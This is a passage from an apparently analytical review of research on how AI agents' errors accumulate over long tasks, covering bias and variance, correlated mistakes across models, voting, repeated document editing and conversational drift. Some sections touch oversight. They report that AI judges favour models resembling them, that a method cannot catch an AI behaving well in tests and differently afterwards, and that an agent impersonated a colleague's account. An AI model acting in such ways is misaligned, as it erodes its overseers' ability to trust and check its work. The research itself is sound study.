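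In the earlier release, GPT-5's value for runs from different batches was about 0.3, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Requiring two successes instead of one therefore shortened the tasks it could manage by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas a constant hazard would have halved them. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, compared with a factor of four under a constant hazard.

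These numbers don't necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, Zhao's value would be zero, since a second run would add no risk. The results therefore fit an agent that either can or can't do a task, and whose failures depend less on luck at each step than (1 − p)^n implies.

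Zhao is careful about this. To read the result as a hazard that rises within a task, one has to assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data can't test that assumption. The alternative is that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that METR's type of curve describes the data. (The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and reports having checked the proofs and results.)

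The criticism of the curves is better supported than the new estimates, because it requires only that some tasks are harder than others. It means that Hamilton's result was not a good reason for Ord to give up constant hazards. Repeated runs are evidence against constant hazards for some leading models, but the departure from constant is in the opposite direction from the one that persuaded Ord. Zhao suggests settling the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

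### Steps that matter more than others

The formula (1 − p)^n also assumes that every step is equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply a different model to the tokens that a language model produces. They divide tokens into a few key ones, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and nearby text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance that the whole text is correct is roughly

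(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. (Here k is a number of tokens, not the correction strength.) Suppose the error rate is 1% for key tokens and practically zero for the others. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, the chance of a correct text is 40%, compared with one in 23,000 if every token had a 1% error rate.

In longer texts, the chance depends on how quickly k grows. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, a text of 10,000 tokens contains 900 of them, and the chance falls to about one in 8,500. This is still exponential decay, only slower. If k grows with the square root of the length, the chance is about 6%, and if k stops growing at 90, it stays at 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues think k grows more slowly than the text, but their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If that percentage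 is fixed, k grows in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark, so these patterns of decay are arguments rather than curves fitted to data.

The idea carries over to agents, since choosing the wrong database at the start of a project is likely to matter more than naming a variable badly. Agents' failures also seem to depend on earlier steps. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that coding agents often display measurable signs of strain before they fail, which would not happen if every step had the same independent risk of failure. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right, because the formula gives a clear prediction, and departures from it can show whether errors cluster, tasks differ or agents recover.

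All of these analyses concern when a run breaks, and pass-or-fail data do not show whether positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the city counts an award as a failure if it is more than €300 off. One AI overpays every grant by €400, while another pays €400 too much or too little at random. Both fail every time, but after 1,000 grants the first has overpaid by €400,000 and the second is typically off by about €13,000 in total. A third AI that overpays every grant by €200 never fails, but costs the city an extra €200,000 over the same 1,000 grants.

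## Experiments on whether AI errors are random or systematic

Pass-or-fail records can separate random errors from systematic ones if an AI attempts the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They were following up co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis that more intelligent entities behave less consistently.

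### Thirty attempts at the same task

Hägele and colleagues split the error into squared bias and variance, as the error equation does, but for repeated answers to a single question. Statisticians usually estimate the two by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied only chance elements of each run, such as the random seed and the worked examples in the prompt. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. They mainly report the share of the total error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. A share of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a share of 1 means its errors have no consistent part.

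The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems from GitHub (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The models, all from 2025, were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters.

In the programming problems, unit tests check the model's code, and each test scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes in a share q of the runs, its average score is 1 − q below perfect, so the squared bias is (1 − q)². The variance is q(1 − q). The total error is their sum, 1 − q, and variance makes up a share q of it. Variance is therefore 10% of the error on a test that passes in 3 of 30 runs, and 90% on one that passes in 27. Over the whole benchmark, variance's share of the error is roughly the chance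 that a test the model has just failed would pass if it tried again.

The share of a model's error that comes from variance can therefore rise as the model improves. If a model used to fail a test every time and now fails half the time, its error has halved, but the share from variance has risen from zero to 50%.

### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and divided them into equal groups. The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, its share was also larger for problems on which the agents took more actions. Both bias and variance grew with length, but variance grew faster. With Qwen3 on GPQA, the relationship was almost the same for every model size.

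Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had a much higher share of variance than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. Differences between questions can't explain that gap, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a model that gets confused in one run may both reason longer and give an unusual answer. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that length itself isn't the cause.

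The paper suggests that variance builds up along a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, but it doesn't test a mechanism. Such a buildup would be a random walk with a feedback factor near 1. METR's repeated runs are a reason for caution, because all of a model's runs on a task usually ended the same way. METR's figures cover successes as well as failures, and whole tasks instead of single unit tests, so both results can be right.

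On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest. They also asked the safety questions without answer options and converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The replies generally varied more when the models reasoned longer. The researchers could not measure bias because there was no defined right answer.

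Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, with a lot of noise. This may be partly due to how the share is calculated. On hard questions, a larger model often goes from always wrong to sometimes right, which adds variance. On easy questions, it has already eliminated most of its occasional errors, leaving the ones it makes every time.

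### Learning to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimiser. The optimiser starts at a random point in a four-dimensional landscape shaped like a long, narrow bowl and moves towards the bottom in small steps of fixed length. The models learned from 20,000 of its paths and then had to find the bottom on their own, starting each step where the last one ended.

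This is imitation learning with decisions on a continuous scale, where theory allows errors to grow quickly. The share of error due to variance did rise with the number of steps. Smaller models eventually lost the path and stagnated, which limited their variance. Larger models followed the path for longer and reduced both bias and variance, but they reduced bias much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

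This experiment measured a different kind of variance, across 4,096 starting points rather than across repeated runs from the same one. Repeated runs would have been identical, because the models always chose their most probable output. The models' errors had less and less of a common direction across different situations, but the experiment can't show whether a model would repeat an error in the same situation. Variance across situations is the more useful kind for the treasurer's accounts, because errors that vary this way cancel when the AI handles many different applications.

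### Criticism of the measure

The paper's conclusion drew more objections than its measurements did. Hägele and colleagues argue that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper defines "incoherence" as a ratio but draws conclusions about incoherence in the everyday sense. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is very incoherent, but the post argues that this is no reason to feel reassured.

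The post also disputes the emphasis on size. Another family of models, Gemma 3, became more coherent with size on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less coherent only on the hardest. In the experiment with the artificial optimiser, the small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it. The post argues that this kind of bias is little guide to an AI that can do what people want but is inclined to do something else. The method also would not detect an AI that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. The post does accept that the paper could have honestly reported the result on length.

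One of the researchers agreed with some of this criticism. They said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and in the revised blog post Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with intelligence "inconsistent". In the discussion under the criticism, one of them still defended the research because error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in the main comparison. But one of those two is the artificial optimiser, and the other is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by either intelligence or coherence. Neither involves a language model in use, so the critics seem to be right about size.

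Part of a model's bias can come from training it towards the wrong objective, and this may matter more than any of the findings above. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks contained no meaningful bias of this kind, since a multiple-choice question has a known answer. They expect other errors to shrink as models become more capable, and worry that this bias would then dominate. In the city's case, an AI trained to minimise complaints would have this bias, because clubs that receive too much money never complain.

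### What the shares mean for a running total

Even when most of an AI's squared error is variance, a constant bias can outweigh the noise over many decisions. If variance makes up a share s of the squared error, the crossover (σ/b)², after which the bias outweighs the noise, is s/(1 − s) decisions. The crossover is nine decisions at a share of 90%, 99 at 99%, and about 10,000 at 99.99%, the share for the city's AI. If the figures in the LessWrong post stand for variance and squared bias, its very incoherent model would reach the crossover after 1,000 decisions.

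However, Hägele and colleagues measure bias separately for each question, and it may point in different directions on different questions. Suppose the AI gives the rowing club €800 too much in all 30 runs and the choir €800 too little in all 30 runs. Both errors would count as pure bias, but they cancel in the city's total. In the terms of *Noise*, repeated runs measure occasion noise, while level noise and pattern noise both count as bias. Only the part of the bias that the grants have in common adds up over a million grants, and measuring it requires averaging signed errors over many different applications. Multiple-choice answers have no sign, so these experiments can't measure that shared bias.

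### Averaging one model's answers

When a model's answers to the same question vary, the obvious remedy is to average several of them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. In each answer the model gave a probability for every option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same.

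Suppose variance and squared bias each make up half of the error. Averaging 32 answers removes about 97% of the variance but only 48% of the error, and averaging more answers can never remove more than half of the error. The city could average 32 answers quite cheaply by asking for 32 proposals before it pays out a grant.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over several attempts is impractical when an agent's actions change the world, because the agent usually can't return to the earlier state and try again. For example, it can't unsend an email that went to the wrong club.

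### Different models, similar mistakes

Averaging over several models could also reduce bias if the models are biased in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions usually have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

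Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with about 2 points for sharing a company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

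Suppose three models vote on each question, each is wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors are independent. Exactly two models are wrong on 9.6% of questions, and all three are wrong on another 0.8%. When exactly two are wrong, they outvote the correct model if they give the same wrong answer. This happens on 3.2% of questions if the two agree a third of the time, and on 5.8% if they agree 60% of the time. Otherwise all three answers differ, so the principal can at least see that something is wrong. The higher rate of agreement reduces these warnings from 6.4% to 3.8% of questions. Real models also tend to miss the same questions, so the damage is greater than this.

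Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to the city's grants because it has signed errors. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 equally noisy models would reduce the typical error by 78%. With a correlation of 0.65, it reduces the error by only about 18%, the same as averaging about one and a half independent models.

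The true correlation is probably lower than the measured one. Every model's error is measured against the same human rating, so any mistake by the human makes the models' errors look more alike. If human and model mistakes were equally large and independent, the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a benchmark of more than 12,000 that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. When every model gives the same answer and the answer key differs, the key may be wrong. Wrong keys could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, they account for at most 7.5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 30% for a model that scores 90%.

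*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree because both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their score is 0.5. For equally accurate models, this score is exactly the correlation ρ between their errors. Goel and colleagues refined it by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar errors, even though the comparison covered only models of similar accuracy from different developers.

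Shared errors also limit how well one AI can check another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that shared errors inflate marks because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as correct. At the average rate of agreement on Helm, a judge would approve 60% of a model's wrong answers to questions that the judge also gets wrong.

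A supervisor seems to be more useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model it trains. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger models improved more when the two models' errors were less similar before training. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Neither experiment establishes causation, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

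Results from October 2026 suggest that models still tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models outvoting strong ones may account for some of that gap. But a majority vote of 15 models with independent errors would be right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time, so shared errors clearly make the vote much less accurate.

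The benchmark paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answer. That inference is weak because, if the questions have four options, 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

### Voting before each step

Voting works very well when errors really are independent. Suppose three voters each choose between a right and a wrong answer and are wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together these make

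3p² − 2p³

| Error rate of each voter | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 60% | 65% | 62% |

(The last column assumes that all three voters give the same answer half the time and decide independently otherwise.)

When voters each have an error rate of 1%, voting reduces errors by a factor of more than 30 if their errors are independent, but only by about half if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Voting increases errors when each voter is wrong more often than right.

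The same applies to repeated answers from one model. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong. A majority vote over three answers cuts the error rate to 2.8% if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, but the rate stays at 10% if the model always fails the same tenth of the questions.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a single mistake counts as failure. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

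Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move, giving it only the information needed for that move. It repeats the call until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. It also discards answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. The system completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason at length before answering.

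The mathematics is the gambler's ruin problem again. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability p, all wrong votes go to the same alternative, and an answer needs a lead of v votes. The chance that the wrong answer wins is

pᵛ / (pᵛ + (1 − p)ᵛ)

With p = 1%, a single answer per move would typically fail after about a hundred moves. A lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in 970,000, which still gives only about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four reduces it to one in 96 million and raises the chance to 99%. This takes about four answers per move. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead of only about five. Even with p = 10%, a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten answers per move, would give a 98% chance of success.

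MAKER votes before the disk moves, so it avoids the difficulty with irreversible actions. An agent could do the same in other work whenever it can propose an action without carrying it out. But the puzzle is also convenient because its steps are known in advance, each step has a definite right answer, and two votes count as the same only if they match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to automatically find a good way to divide a task into steps. Exact matching could also fail to settle the size of a choir's grant, since three proposals might be €4,900, €5,000 and €5,150, and none would have a majority. The city could take the middle one, but it would still have to decide whether a difference of €100 matters.

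The method also requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. If a model has a 60% chance of making one particular mistake, requiring a lead of four votes raises the chance of that mistake to about 84%. In the Towers of Hanoi, one such step would probably have ruined the whole run. In the city's case, the AI usually misreads a particular phrase, so voting would make a misreading more likely in every application that contains it.

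## Experiments on long chains of delegated steps

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, voting removed wrong moves before they could affect the next one. Most delegated work has no such check, so each step builds on the earlier steps' output, including any mistakes. Experiments on such chains seem to contradict each other. In some, damage keeps building up or mistakes lead to more mistakes, while in one, deviation stays roughly level. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment passes from one step to the next and in whether the AI has information it could use to correct itself.

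### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 to measure how much of a document survives repeated editing by an AI. Checking every edit against a correct version would take far too much expert time, so they paired each edit with its inverse. In one task, the AI splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one chronological ledger. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. Since each round trip should end where it began, the researchers can run any number in a row.

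The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, genealogy and music notation. The AI receives the document to be edited along with a larger amount of related but irrelevant material, as it might in an office. For each field, a program converts the edited document into structured data and scores how well it matches the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms does not.

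Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 edits. The last column below shows what the score would have been if every round trip had lost the same share of the remaining content as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | With constant proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.6% |
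| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | below 0.1% |

Every model did better than constant proportional loss would predict, but the margins varied widely. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so results from short tests are a poor guide to how models will perform on long tasks.

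The researchers then extended the test to 100 edits for four models. GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7% and GPT 4.1 at 33.3%. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in its first round trip and about 0.8% in its tenth. Over the last fifty edits, it was still losing around 0.5% per round trip.

Errors in a document rarely cancel. If an AI updating a city's register of grants enters one grant €400 too high and another €400 too low, the total is still right, but two entries are wrong. A later edit would correct them only if it happened to restore the right figures.

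### Why the loss slows down

Correction is an unlikely explanation because each edit takes place in a new session, and the AI never sees the original document again. It might notice that 800 grams of butter is odd for a small cake, but it has no record of the right amount.

Saturation is more plausible, especially for weak models. GPT 5 Nano's score fell only from 10.3% to 10.0% over its last four edits, when there was little left to lose. Earlier errors can also make later edits impossible by removing the content the instruction refers to. An AI judge found that this had happened in 8% of the edits from the worst-scoring round trips. Most sets of documents also come with fewer than ten different edits, so the AI has to repeat some. An edit that has already broken the fragile parts of a document may do less damage the next time.

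Differences between documents could also slow the average loss, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks lowers a pooled hazard rate. Suppose a third of the documents lose 17% of their remaining content in every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average score is then 94% after 2 edits, 80% after 10 and 72% after 20. GPT 5.4's actual scores were 94.3%, 79.4% and 71.5%. After 100 edits, this mixture would still have 67% of the content, compared with the 58.7% that GPT 5.4 kept, so the easier documents must be losing something too. (Many other mixtures would fit about as well.)

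The timing of large failures helps to separate these explanations. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. Such failures account for about 80% of the total loss. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of documents had a critical failure in the first round trip. Among documents that had none in the first seven round trips, the rate of first critical failures over the next three was only about 5% per round trip. Most of these documents were still largely intact, so having little content left to lose can't explain their lower failure rate. Either these documents were easier, or the AI was repeating edits it had already shown it could do.

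Differences in difficulty therefore seem to explain much of the slowing, and the results show no sign of a pull back towards the original. Difficulty varied widely between fields. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even the best model reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The average curve also describes individual documents poorly. Most round trips do little damage, but an occasional one removes a tenth of the content or more. A city clerk could catch some of these failures by counting the entries in the grant register before and after each edit. This check would work better with weaker models, which mostly delete content, than with the leading models, which mostly leave the entries in place but introduce errors into them.

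Laban and colleagues also argue that the harm from longer documents compounds over time, but in GPT 5.4 it grew more slowly than if each round trip had added the same amount. Each additional thousand tokens lowered the model's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20, which is only five times the harm after ten times as many edits. The harm from irrelevant documents fits the argument better. It rose from 0.4 to 6.3 points for GPT 5.4, although for GPT 5.1 it only doubled, from 3.3 to 6.5.

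### How far the benchmark applies to real work

The paper attracted enough attention that its authors published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of delegation with little human checking, and say it doesn't measure whether users get what they need. They also say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, which is plausible, but they give no figures for how much these measures help. In the original experiment, giving four models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, though the authors warn against treating that simple set-up as typical of commercial products.

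The test may overstate the errors that would build up in practice, because few offices would restructure the same ledger twenty times, and they would probably keep a backup. It may also understate them, because the AI judge found that models only partially carried out about one edit in six, and a half-finished edit is usually easier to undo. The test also leaves out tasks that have no inverse, such as shortening a report or deciding who gets a grant.

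Newer models are likely to score higher. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. However, even a much better model could not recover what it had lost without access to the original, so its errors would still accumulate, though more slowly.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

In DELEGATE-52, the model receives the damaged document but not the conversation in which the damage occurred. Chatbots and agents can usually see their earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this with a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

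Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its error rate rose over the turns. A constant rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to give that result, far higher than the rate on the first turn. The rise came from new mistakes, not from wrong totals carried over from earlier turns, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had.

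Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, whatever it contains. To separate this effect from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell, even in larger models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

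Here each error causes m further errors on average, but the experiment doesn't show whether m stays below 1. Suppose the error rate is 1% when the history is clean, and one wrong answer among the first hundred adds half a percentage point. If the *share* of wrong answers matters, the error rate levels off at 2%, which corresponds to an m of 0.5. If the *number* of wrong answers matters, each mistake adds half a point for the rest of the conversation. A mistake with 100 turns to go directly causes 0.5 further mistakes, and one with 300 turns to go causes 1.5. The error rate would reach about 4.5% after 300 turns and 50% after about 780. We can't tell which is right from accuracy at turn 100, because one error in a hundred answers is also a 1% share.

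Several remedies had limited success. Asking models to check their previous total helped some at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. Majority voting helped only slightly, perhaps because every vote was based on the same flawed history. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. This is easy when the model needs only the latest total, but an agent halfway through a software project needs to remember much more of what it has done.

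The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helps. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

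In terms of the mathematical model, reasoning reduced this source of m to roughly zero. In another test, where models had to add many numbers in a single turn, reasoning made mistakes much rarer but did not eliminate them. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps if the error rate is constant. Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432 steps.

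Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem than it was in 2025, but the direct evidence for this comes from one family of models and one artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks and estimated that about 20% resembled self-conditioning for general research questions, 33% for online shopping and 48% for simulated household chores. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do the task, rather than because of its earlier failures.

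### A drift that seems to level off

Dongre and colleagues reach the most optimistic conclusion, that drift during a conversation is bounded and that simple reminders can reduce it. At each turn, they compare the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. If the tested model gives a possible next token the probability q and the reference model gives it p, the difference for that token is log(q/p). The average of this difference over all possible tokens, weighted by q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and has no upper limit.

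In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal style while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. The conversations lasted about eight to ten turns. Divergence rose and fell without any lasting growth. The researchers used the line-fitting test to check these divergence measurements for a restoring pull. The estimated equilibrium is the point where the line predicts no change.

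| Model | Slope, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Slope, with reminders | Equilibrium, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The feedback factor is 1 plus the slope, so a slope of −1 means a feedback factor of zero, and the divergence at one turn has no influence on the next. Any series of unrelated readings has a slope of about −1, as the auditor's random misreadings did. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force, but the results for Llama-3.1-70B look like errors that don't carry over at all, which stay bounded even without a restoring force.

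The effect of reminders on Llama-3.1-8B is even harder to interpret. A slope of −2.44 gives a feedback factor of −1.44, which would make the error swing above and below 17.6 by growing amounts and never settle there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium was higher with reminders.

Each line also appears to be fitted to only seven points, the changes between eight successive turns. The approximate correction for short series implies that a random walk of eight turns would have a slope of about −0.5 on average. Most of the slopes here are at least twice as steep, so the short series alone probably doesn't explain them. But the uncertainty is large with seven points, and eight turns are too few to show slow growth over hundreds of turns.

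The simulated customer conversations provide better evidence that reminders help. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12% for the three models tested, the two Llama models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An AI judge also rated the replies as more faithful to the customer's goal. For example, the average rating for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.8 to 3.3 out of 5.

Using GPT-4.1 as the reference causes another problem. Two models can word the same faithful reply very differently, so much of the measured divergence may be unrelated to the user's goal. If GPT-4.1 drifted from the goal in the same way as the tested model, the measure would show no drift. Dongre and colleagues argue that GPT-4.1 is stable because its divergence from itself stays below 0.05. However, elsewhere in the paper they put this divergence at about 0.7, and their own fit gives 1.8.

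For delegated decisions, the most important limitation of divergence is that it measures how far each reply deviates but leaves out the consequences of earlier deviations. Suppose the model playing the customer accepts the wrong flight at the third turn. At the fourth turn, both models read that the customer has accepted it, and both may ask for a receipt. Their divergence is then zero, although the customer still has the wrong ticket. Bounded drift in Dongre and colleagues' experiment can therefore be compatible with accumulating damage in DELEGATE-52. A model that added one mistake to a document in every session could have constant divergence while the document kept getting worse.

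### Wrong beliefs inside agents

An agent's picture of the situation, including which orders it thinks it has cancelled, connects its replies to their consequences. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) reconstruct this picture from the record of the agent's actions and compare it with the true state of the simulated environment. They define an error cascade as an unbroken run of steps in which the difference exceeds a set threshold.

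In simulated customer service, errors clustered more than independent errors would. A two-state model, in which an agent that is wrong at one step tends to be wrong at the next, explained more of the clustering. In a puzzle with an adjustable number of steps, the largest cascades grew as the task got longer. Song and Cai describe the growth of errors as bounded, but this is weak evidence that errors were corrected. Their error measure uses normalised components, and every task ends after a fixed number of steps, so neither the error nor the length of a cascade could have grown without limit.

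Their results from simulated household tasks are more informative. Agents quickly abandoned wrong beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance at each step of correcting a wrong belief and a 20% chance of abandoning a correct one. The chance that it's wrong levels off at about 29% (0.2 divided by 0.7), however long the task. This resembles a steady offset, where correction and new errors balance at a level above zero.

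Song and Cai also found that agents can keep taking valid actions while their understanding of the task is wrong. On questions that require research, this mismatch was largest when agents drew intermediate conclusions. A supervisor who only checks whether each action is valid would miss these errors. Early warning signs predicted later failure only slightly better than chance, and about as well as task difficulty did.

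In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of these no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem. None of the responses fully removed the error.

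In one case outside this sample, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. This single early error persisted in full until the end of the run without growing, as it would with a feedback factor of 1.

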